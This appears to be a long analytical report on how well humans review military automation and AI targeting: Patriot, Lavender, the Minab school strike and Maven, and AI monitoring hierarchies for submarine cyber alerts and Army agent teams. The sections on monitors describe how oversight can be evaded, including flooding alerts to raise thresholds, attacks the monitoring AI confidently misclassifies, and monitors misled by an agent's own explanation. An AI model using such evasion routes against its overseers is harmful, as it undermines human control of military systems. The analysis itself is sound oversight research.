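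AI agents make it harder to judge how much checking is enough. Richard and colleagues point out that operators can calibrate their reliance on a system only against a defined baseline of its performance. They add that an agent that retains information between sessions may no longer behave as it did in testing, even if nobody has announced a change. An officer might find in March that checking one item in 20 is enough. By June the agent could be wrong twice as often, and the officer, still checking one item in 20, would see few of the extra errors.

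## What do military operations show about hurried human review?

Missed errors are harder to count in a war than in an experiment, where researchers plant the errors themselves. A wartime error may never come to light unless it kills or nearly kills someone. Investigators and journalists then have to work out what the operator saw, how long the operator had to look and what anyone checked. They have tried to do this for Patriot missile crews in 2003, for Israeli targeting officers in Gaza, and for two American mistakes during the 2026 war with Iran.

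### One minute to identify a missile

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects, classifies and shoots down aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, and in semi-automatic mode an operator has to approve the launch. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot.

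A British board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado, and the Ministry of Defence published a summary in 2004. The Patriot crew saw a track that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like theirs. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft normally answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

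The crew had followed their rules, but the board found several problems behind the decision. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many such weapons around the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked wider information about who was flying nearby. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had little practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

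The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in January 2005 that real missiles had been rare. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had recognised all nine missiles but mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false warnings, so nearly half of its missile warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. Warnings from the same software would deserve much more trust in a war with heavy missile attacks and few friendly planes. The panel described Patriot's procedures as largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control.

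John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, describes the crews' training in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The Army taught set drills more than judgement, and moved people to other posts before they had gained much experience. Hawley argues that operators without that expertise can't tell when the software is wrong, so their supervision is mostly nominal. In his account of the Hornet shootdown, a battery received an order only to ready its launchers, because of what looked like a ballistic missile. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

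The evidence on Patriot is the best of these cases because official investigators could question the crews and examine the equipment. It is also the only case with an official figure for how long the operators had to decide. But nobody measured the crews' workload. The operators who shot down the Tornado had one decision to make, with very little time and a misleading display, so a long queue of tasks doesn't seem to have been the problem.

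### Twenty seconds per person in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

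One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. The main check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles. The officers said nobody required them to examine the intelligence behind each target. The army had approved this use of the list after people checked a sample and found it about 90% accurate. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the investigation's description of personnel as a "rubber stamp" for a system with an error rate of up to 10%.

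Spending five minutes instead of 20 seconds confirming that a target was a man would have done little good. That check can catch a woman whom the software marked by mistake, but it can't show that a particular man is a civilian. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, $d$, the chance that the check reveals an error, would be close to zero for the most likely kind of error.

The short reviews are also hard to explain by the volume of targets alone. Reviewing 50 targets at 20 seconds each takes about 17 minutes. The officers had other duties and described constant pressure from above to produce more targets, but an officer could have spent five minutes on each of the 50 in just over four hours. If their account is right, the army decided that a closer look wasn't necessary.

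The Israeli military disputes the account. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Both sides could be describing the same database, but they disagree about whether people treated its output as a decision. The testimony of six officers with direct experience is significant evidence, particularly because some of it was about their own conduct. However, the officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how common the 20-second check was without review logs.

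### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Other counts range from about 120 children to at least 175 people. On 11 March, the New York Times reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, according to Human Rights Watch.

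The strike raised the question of whether people had approved targets too quickly. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. The first day's average was one target every 86 seconds, but this would equal the time spent reviewing each target only if one person had reviewed them all, one after another, within those 24 hours.

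The average time available for review depends on how many people shared the work and when they started:

$$\text{review time per target} = \frac{\text{reviewers} \times \text{hours each}}{\text{targets}}$$

The table shows how much the answer varies for 1,000 targets. The numbers of reviewers are invented because the Pentagon hasn't published the real number.

| Reviewers | When they work | Hours each | Time per target |
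|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The day of the strikes | 24 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | The day of the strikes | 12 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | The two days before | 24 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | The two days before | 24 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

These figures are averages, and a reviewer may approve an isolated radar site in a minute but spend an afternoon on a building in a city. If several people must approve each target, each person has only part of the average time.

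The timing of the Minab strike also makes the first day's tempo an unlikely explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an Iranian governor's statement that the missile hit at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing began. Whoever approved the target almost certainly did so before most of that day's strikes. They may still have been rushed, since the opening attack required a very long target list, but the 86-second figure doesn't measure how rushed they were.

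### Did the software or the people fail?

Maven Smart System, the software that operators use to find targets and plan strikes, was central to the campaign. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* reported that Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but that a human always made the final decision on what to strike (quoted in Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). In that statement, he did not say what the person looked at or how long they took.

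Critics suspected that people had accepted Maven's suggestions without checking them. In a letter about the strikes, quoted by Common Dreams, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives a different explanation, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the school stood in a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners choose in advance. Central Command had compiled its list of such targets over decades, and military lawyers reviewed it. AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets.

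According to the same article, people would also have reviewed the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this. Recent images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, but a reviewer who had only the old images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

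This explanation fits the early hour of the strike, but it relies heavily on how the US normally chooses targets rather than on documentation of how this one was approved. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear but also says the school was on an AI-generated target list. If so, software may have handled the target even though people had created the faulty record.

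A stale record and too much reliance on software could both be part of the explanation. An old database entry could have passed into Maven, which could have ranked it alongside hundreds of others for people to approve. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. A clean, ranked list can make old information look current. No public evidence shows whether that happened with Minab.

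Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. That depends on which data it can access. Software might have detected the walls by comparing new images with old ones, but if it had read only the target database, it would have identified the site as a naval base.

### The note that never arrived

A Los Angeles Times investigation, recounted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, provides the best evidence that the problem began long before the strike. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site, which the US had classified as an Iranian naval facility, and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders who used the database. People reviewed the building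 several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already listed technical and operational risks to MARS in *Defense Intelligence*. One analyst did the review properly, but the result was lost because passing it on depended on someone copying it from one system to another.

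A reviewer just before the war could still have caught the mistake, but only by looking outside the target file. According to Albergotti, an internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. If such a search takes five minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 83 hours, or one 12-hour shift for seven people. Spread over the seven years since the analyst's note, that work would have been trivial. It is therefore hard to believe that the military as a whole lacked the time, though the few people doing this work may well have lacked it.

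Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. A shortage of specialists makes errors more likely, which is a reason to strike fewer targets until there are enough people to check them.

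The military has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the accuracy of intelligence about a target. One former senior intelligence official told the newspaper it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. If vetting was skipped, the main failure was omitting that check rather than keeping the review short. Otherwise, the open question is why vetting missed the school.

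The Pentagon's inquiry could answer this, but the Pentagon hadn't published the findings by the end of July. According to CNN, the investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. In July, a defence official called the investigation ongoing, and another US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. CNN's sources said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what service members told the investigators, so commanders who were still launching strikes couldn't learn from it.

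By early July, the military had also not ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts go through all the relevant images and other sources. CNN's sources said this stage could have run alongside the inquiry, but a US official said the inquiry replaced it.

On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). Alaska Native News' *Five Months After US Bombing of Iranian Elementary School* (2026) reported on 30 July that the Pentagon still hadn't released them. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the US was behind the strikes on the school and a sports facility, and that they were war crimes (Geo News, *UN mission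 finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). That finding doesn't establish how the reviewers worked or what Maven showed them. According to Keating, Bloomberg reported the same month that Palantir, which makes Maven, had changed it to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending targets.

### A false report in a familiar format

In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. This report reached the people who would act on it without difficulty, whereas the correct note at Minab did not.

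According to Schuler's (2026) summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

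The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts. Later readers saw a finished report in a familiar format, which normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources, so they had no obvious sign that this one needed a closer check. Having several people read a report doesn't help much if each assumes that someone earlier checked the evidence.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but it would mean that the analyst relied on the chatbot instead of looking for other evidence. The public accounts don't describe what else the analyst looked at, the analyst's workload, or how long the analyst spent on the answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their data long before AI. She thinks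 AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

The evidence is thin. It comes from four anonymous sources, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. One of the four judged that the episode "almost started a war". Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command didn't immediately respond to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

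Human review eventually worked because an interception at sea takes time to organise, and officials could use that time to go back to the sources. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to act and could not do the same. A similar false report about a target for a missile strike might have gone uncorrected.

### Would more time have helped?

If hurry caused these failures, giving the reviewers more time should have prevented them. The cases differ on this.

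| Case | Time for review | Likely effect of more time |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | About a minute | Probably decisive, because the track would have changed |
| Hornet | Unclear | Little, unless someone noticed the automatic mode |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Little with the same check, more if officers examined the intelligence |
| Minab | Unknown | Little with the same file, more with new images or a search |
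| Chinese ship | Unknown | Probably useful, since a closer look found the error |

In most of these operations, whether more time would have helped depends on what the reviewer would have done with it. Even the Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado needed extra seconds mainly because their software used poor criteria and their battery lacked some of its communications equipment. If either problem had been fixed, one minute might have been enough.

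The effects of commanders' demands are also hard to separate from those of workload. An officer whose superiors want more targets may spend 20 seconds on each because there are too many to review carefully, or because reviewing them carefully and rejecting many would get the officer into trouble. More staff would help with the first problem but might not change the second. Lavender's critics and defenders disagree about which checks the rules required, and measuring workload would not settle that.

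These cases are also a poor guide to how often review fails. They became public because something went wrong, and nobody outside the military knows how many bad targets reviewers rejected in the same weeks. If American reviewers removed 200 civilian buildings from the list before the war and missed one, their review was much better than Minab alone suggests, though it still failed to protect the people in the school. If they removed none, the review may have been close to a formality.

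Records from the Iran campaign could show more clearly how workload affected review. The Pentagon could compare how often reviewers rejected targets in busy and quiet hours, and how long they spent on each. A lower rejection rate in busy hours would suggest that hurry mattered, but only if the targets were similar, since planners had longer to remove mistakes from the first day's list than from targets that came up during the fighting. Even a perfect comparison would miss an error like the one at Minab if the reviewers had only the old file, because they would have approved the target even with more time.

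## How would AI take over routine monitoring?

AI could give a reviewer newer evidence to compare with an out-of-date target file, and could help the operator at the river crossing with 32 checks an hour. In a monitoring hierarchy, AI monitors watch other systems and pass selected matters up to people. The escalation threshold is the level of risk or doubt at which they do so.

### Four layers and four stages

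The bottom layer of the hierarchy consists of the systems doing the work, such as drones, target-recognition software and planning agents. Above them, AI monitors compare what each system does with its orders, its limits and other evidence. A third layer sorts and summarises what the monitors find. The operator is at the top and mostly sees what the third layer sends up.

At the river crossing, the monitors would compare the eight drones' checkpoint summaries with the commander's orders every 15 minutes. The sorting layer might then mark seven drones as normal and flag one as slow to follow a correction, so the operator would have one drone to look into instead of eight.

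*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that automation can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For decisions, the model has a ten-step scale. At step 1 the computer gives no help, at step 5 it carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, and at step 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the drones that fired unless the operator vetoed the shot within 30 seconds were at step 6.

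| Stage | What an operator does without monitors | What the hierarchy takes over | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Opens each drone's report and camera feed | Collects every report and sensor log | Monitors |
| Analysing | Compares each report with the orders | Scores how likely it is that something is wrong, and groups related findings | Monitors and sorting layer |
| Deciding | Judges whether a problem matters and what to do | Selects which findings go to a person, and may recommend a response | Sorting layer |
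| Acting | Corrects, restricts or recalls a drone | Closes routine findings, and may pause a drone | Either, if the rules allow it |

The decisions in the third row are easy to overlook because filtering alerts seems to be only analysis. However, nobody will make a decision about an event that the monitor keeps off the screen. A commander can therefore truthfully say that people make every decision put to them, even though software determines which decisions those are.

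### Filtering, summarising, prioritising and acting

The middle layers can handle an event in several ways, and each can fail differently. In Sahoo's river mission, the commander told all eight drones to ignore a false target, but one moved only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere.

A filter with a loose limit would hide that drone's report. A summary would include the drone but could obscure the problem. If the other seven drones complied fully, the formation's average compliance would be 92.5%, which looks like success. A priority list would keep all eight reports and might put this one first. If the list put it last, the operator would find it only by reaching the end. An operator with time for 120 items on a list of 200 would miss the last 80, just as if a filter had removed them.

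Software that acts could restrict the drone before the operator knows about the problem. That may be the right response, and is sometimes the only one fast enough, but it is also the hardest to undo. An operator can correct for a badly ordered list by reading further, and for a bad filter by opening the log. If the software wrongly grounds the only drone watching the crossing, the operator can't go back and see what the drone would have seen.

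### A design for submarines

Conklin and colleagues propose a monitoring hierarchy for a submarine's cyber defences. They report no test of it and call its central claim a hypothesis. In their design, the fire control technician, who tracks nearby vessels and plans weapon use, would also watch a security display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. Malicious software might appear in the same list as a notice about outdated printer firmware.

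An AI tool investigates each event and writes a reasoning trace, a step-by-step justification of its classification. The technician is supposed to review the traces, but they arrive faster than anyone can read them. The design therefore sets how much human attention each trace gets.

The first step is to score the risk using the AI's confidence and uncertainty, signs of whether the trace reflects how the AI reached its answer, and features such as the trace's length. Longer traces tend to go with harder cases and slower human review, so length also helps to estimate how long a review would take the technician.

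The second step is to estimate the crew's load from data that the boat already records. The table gives the proposed rules.

| Signal | High load | Medium load | Low load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency or self-defence | Weapon powered, torpedo in the water, person overboard or countermeasures display active | | |
| Depth | Periscope depth or travelling on the surface | On the surface to communicate, or in dock | Deep |
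| Nearby contacts | More than 15 | 5 to 15 | Fewer than 5, or all beyond about 3 nautical miles |
| Hull openings | Torpedo tube or dry deck shelter open | | |
| Manoeuvres | Three or more in the past hour | | |
| Training | | | Training displays or simulated data active |

Any emergency signal sets the load to high. The rules don't specify the load level when other signals disagree, for example when a boat is running deep with 16 contacts around it. Conklin and colleagues present the rules as candidates that researchers still have to calibrate against recorded data and people's review performance. The software uses the load estimate to set a budget for human review, which shrinks as the load rises.

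The third step is to estimate cyber exposure, the likelihood that the boat's current outside connections could let in a real attack. The design keeps exposure separate from load because one can rise while the other falls. During a routine communications window, the crew has time to spare and the boat is exposed, so the software should send more alerts to the technician. When the boat is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection, the crew is busy and exposure is low, so minor alerts can wait.

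Finally, the software picks one of four depths of review for each trace:

1. The AI handles the event and records it in a log.
2. The technician checks the riskiest step in the trace.
3. The technician audits the whole trace.
4. The crew sends the matter to a cyber team on shore, if the boat can communicate.

The software uses the available review time for the most valuable reviews first. Suppose checking one step takes a minute and a full audit takes five. In a quiet hour with 30 minutes to spare, the technician could do four full audits and check one step in each of ten other traces. In a busy hour with six minutes to spare, they might check one step in each of six traces and leave everything else to the AI.

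### Does the threshold move the right way?

Hiding more from the technician when the crew is busy is dangerous because, as Conklin and colleagues acknowledge, the busiest conditions are often those in which an intrusion would do the most damage. To address this, they raise the threshold under high load only for low-value traces, and lower it under high exposure whatever the load.

Hiding low-value traces works only if the software can recognise them. The risk score comes largely from the AI's own output, so an attack that the AI confidently mistakes for a printer notice would be among the first things the software hides. The exposure estimate might not help, because it is based on current outside connections, and malware installed in port could become active while the boat is deep and disconnected.

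An enemy might also try to manipulate the load estimate. Conklin and colleagues leave out non-cyber alert volume and the rate of display changes, partly because an attacker might influence them, but they list "the alert volume itself" as an input to the capacity estimate. If that includes cyber alerts, an attacker could set off hundreds of harmless ones to make the crew seem overloaded, which would raise the threshold for the alert that matters.

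To keep events from staying hidden, the design saves every trace that the AI handles alone so that someone can audit it later, and it regularly makes the technician review a sample. Conklin and colleagues expect the sampling to reduce complacency, partly by making the automation's reliability variable. That goes beyond the earlier evidence, because the complacency experiments varied how often the computer failed, while sampling changes only how often a person looks.

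### Reading load from the body or the boat

Adaptive automation, which shifts work to a computer when a person is overloaded, is a much older idea. Earlier versions mostly used the person's errors or bodily signals to decide when to shift work. Aricò and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, recorded the brain activity of 12 student air traffic controllers in a realistic simulator. When the recordings indicated that workload had passed a threshold, the simulator switched on extra help. This happened mostly in the demanding parts of the session, as intended.

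Physiological measurement has the advantage of measuring the person doing the job. The submarine's rules would give a novice and a veteran the same score at the same depth with the same contacts, even if one were struggling and the other comfortable. A heart or brain signal could in principle distinguish them, and could also detect the effects of a bad night's sleep. According to Conklin and colleagues, laboratory systems that combine several physiological signals estimate load with better than 90% accuracy. But these systems need eye trackers or sensors on the body, which Conklin and colleagues consider too invasive, fragile or operationally unacceptable for a submarine watch.

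Carmakers have instead tried estimating load from the surroundings. In 2003, Piechulla and colleagues described a BMW that estimated the driver's workload from a map database, traffic sensors and the car's own movements. When the estimate was too high, the car diverted incoming phone calls to voicemail without telling the driver. This resembles the submarine design, though a missed phone call is usually less serious than a missed intrusion.

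Using the boat's data also avoids a feedback loop. If software takes over work because a sailor's heart rate has changed, the sailor may calm down, which prompts the software to hand the work back and starts the cycle again. Handling cyber alerts doesn't change the boat's depth or the number of ships nearby, so those signals don't create this loop. However, they measure the sailor's mental load less directly. The rules count a deep, quiet watch as low load, when the technician should have plenty of capacity for review, but people get worse at detecting rare signals on quiet watches. The design would at least give the technician more traces to examine in those hours.

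### Ten real events in 10,000

However good the load estimate is, the benefit of a monitor depends on how many events it passes up and how many real ones it hides. Suppose that the systems on an eight-hour watch produce 10,000 events, of which ten are real problems. A monitor catches 95% of the real events and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 9{,}990 = 9.5 + 199.8 \approx 209$$

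The operator sees about 209 events instead of 10,000. Looking at all 10,000 for ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours, which is longer than one watch. Spending two minutes on each of the 209 takes about seven hours, which fills most of the watch.

Only 9.5 of the 209 flagged events are real, or 4.5%. The monitor correctly dismisses 98% of harmless events, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber the real events it flags by 21 to one. It also misses one real event every two watches on average. These figures assume that one event in 1,000 is real, which is generous. At the rate Yang and colleagues found in a security operations centre, one in 10,000, the same monitor would flag about 201 events, and only about one in 211 would be real.

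The designer can reduce the number of flagged events by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more of the events it should flag. The table assumes that the monitor keeps the same sensitivity ($d' = 3.7$ in signal detection theory) and changes only how much evidence it needs to flag an event.

| Harmless events flagged | Events passed up | Share that are real | Review time at two minutes each | Real events hidden per watch |
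|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 509 | 1.9% | 17 hours | 0.2 |
| 2% | 209 | 4.5% | 7 hours | 0.5 |
| 1% | 109 | 8.4% | 3.6 hours | 0.8 |
| 0.5% | 59 | 15% | 2 hours | 1.3 |

A threshold that changes with load would move the operator between the rows of this table during the watch. Going from the second row to the last saves five hours of review per full watch but hides nearly one more event. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the operator does with the five hours and how bad a hidden event could be. The first row is worse than it looks because it requires 17 hours of review in an eight-hour watch. The operator would have to skip more than half of the flagged events, including some of the real ones.

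Random checks on the hidden events would find few of the monitor's misses. At the original threshold, about one hidden event in 19,600 is real. An operator who reviewed 50 hidden events every watch would find a real one about once in 390 watches. Such reviews may keep the operator in practice, but they are a very slow way to learn how often the monitor misses real events.

### When a second monitor helps

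A designer could add a second monitor with the same error rates and send the human supervisor anything that either one flags. If the monitors' errors are independent, both miss a real event only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so the pair would miss one real event every 40 watches instead of one every two.

If both monitors miss exactly the same events, the second adds nothing. Most pairs would fall somewhere in between. Where $q$ is the share of real events that each monitor misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), the chance that both miss an event is

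$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

Even a small correlation removes much of the benefit. At 0.1, the pair misses one real event every 14 watches, and at 0.5 it misses one every four. The table compares several arrangements, using the same correlation for false flags and misses.

| Arrangement | Events passed up | Share that are real | One real event hidden every |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 209 | 4.5% | 2 watches |
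| Either of two can flag, independent mistakes | 406 | 2.5% | 40 watches |
| Either of two can flag, correlation 0.5 | 307 | 3.2% | 4 watches |
| Either of two can flag, identical mistakes | 209 | 4.5% | 2 watches |
| Both must flag, independent mistakes | 13 | 69% | 1 watch |

The setup in the second row almost doubles the operator's review time, to 13.5 hours at two minutes per event. The setup in the last row is by far the most pleasant for the operator, with 13 events per watch, most of them real. But it keeps twice as many real events from the operator as a single monitor does, and the operator couldn't tell this from the screen.

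Two monitors can also fail together because conditions are bad for both. Military Times reports that Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, but bad weather still affects any two monitors that use the same camera. Suppose that each monitor misses 1% of real events in clear weather and 21% in fog, and that one watch in five is foggy. Each then misses 5% on average. Even if their mistakes are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same real event once every 11 watches instead of every 40, and nearly all of those shared misses happen in fog.

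Shared data has the same effect. If an old target database lists a school as a naval base, two monitors that rely on it will both accept the error, however different their software is. A weaker monitor that uses recent satellite images could therefore be a more useful addition than a second excellent one that uses the same database. A monitor that judges an AI agent by the agent's own explanation has a similar problem, because a misleading explanation can lead the monitor to repeat the agent's mistake.

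The military is moving its data into fewer systems. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, the Pentagon's AI chief told Defense One, and more than 100,000 personnel now use it, according to Harper. This probably saves operators a lot of switching between screens, but it may also make independent checks harder to find. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US State Department official Steven Feldstein warns that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, design flaws can easily have outsized effects.

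### AI checks at Central Command

US Central Command has added AI checks to its targeting since the Minab strike. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a short news summary from September 2026 based on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more open-source intelligence and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Keating's shorter account also relies on Bloomberg, so it isn't independent confirmation.

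Before Minab, by Albergotti's account, software compared satellite images after a human reviewer had noticed something odd. Since the changes, the software can flag something odd first. At Minab, there were visible signs for it to detect. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's investigation and other sources, reports that besides the new walls and entrance, satellite images showed a playground and sports markings years before the strike. Some targeting experts also hope for automatic cross-checks against services such as Google Maps, The Decoder reports. These checks would be valuable mainly because they would use data from outside the military's own records.

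Of the four stages, Maven's new checks cover gathering and analysis. Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself, and it can't correct the military's official intelligence databases, The Yeshiva World reports. These limits leave decisions to people, but they mean a correct flag may have no lasting effect unless someone updates the record. Updating the record is also the step that failed when an analyst noticed the changes at Minab in 2019.

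People also have to respond to the flags. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, the Pentagon's target-development platform already had alerts to re-verify old intelligence before the strike, and people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". If so, the process lacked a rule that someone had to answer the warning before the target could go forward. A flag that points to a playground in a recent image should be harder to dismiss than a reminder that a file is old. But if the new checks produce 20 false alarms for every real problem, analysts may learn to dismiss those flags too. The public accounts of the changes don't report how often the checks catch real problems or raise false alarms.

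What the monitors check for also depends on what commanders order. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". He also warns that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. A monitor that checks only whether a target file is complete would have passed a complete but outdated file on Minab.

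### Agent teams at Army Cyber Command

Army Cyber Command is building the lower layers of a hierarchy from agents. Lawrence reports that it set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to develop agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and has since added others, including network analyst. The agents first work in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes can't damage the real network. The task force then gradually lets them work in the Army's part of the Defense Department's network.

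The command's operators check the agents' work directly, and the command has not described a separate layer of AI monitors that selects which of the agents' actions people see. Its system is therefore closer to a supervised apprenticeship than to the submarine design. Eubank, the head of the command, says it treats each agent "just like a human operator", with basic permissions at first and more as it is trained.

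This is another kind of moving threshold. The submarine software would reduce human review when the crew is busy, while Army Cyber Command loosens an agent's limits as the agent learns. An agent's record is a better reason to trust it than a lack of time to check its work, but the record has to cover the right conditions. If an agent handles 500 representative routine tasks without an error, its true error rate on such tasks is probably below 0.6%, but that is little evidence of how it would deal with an attacker who is trying to deceive it.

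Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents had "strayed" so far. That is an encouraging sign that they stay within their limits, but an agent that does so can still miss an intruder. To learn how often that happens, the command would need to count missed intrusions, for example by planting known ones in the sandbox.

The Army also plans a larger group of defensive agents under Project Griffin, for which it narrowed more than 100 industry submissions to two. If these agents do much more work than the current ones, the command will have to add people to check them, check a smaller share of their work, or put AI monitors between the agents and their human supervisors.

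## Does handing over routine monitoring lighten the load, and what does the operator lose?

Army Cyber Command could avoid adding people to check its AI agents if AI monitors did the routine checking well enough. The best evidence that this can work comes from breast screening in southern Sweden. Screening is a bit like a quiet watch because nearly every image is normal, and radiologists there find cancer in about five of every 1,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram so that one can catch what the other misses. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), software decided which mammograms needed a second reader.

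### Two readers or one

From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious spots on images that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to read each image without the marks first.

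The first five rows of results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last two come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, in which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted the cancers that appeared between screenings.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
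|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Meetings to settle difficult cases | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

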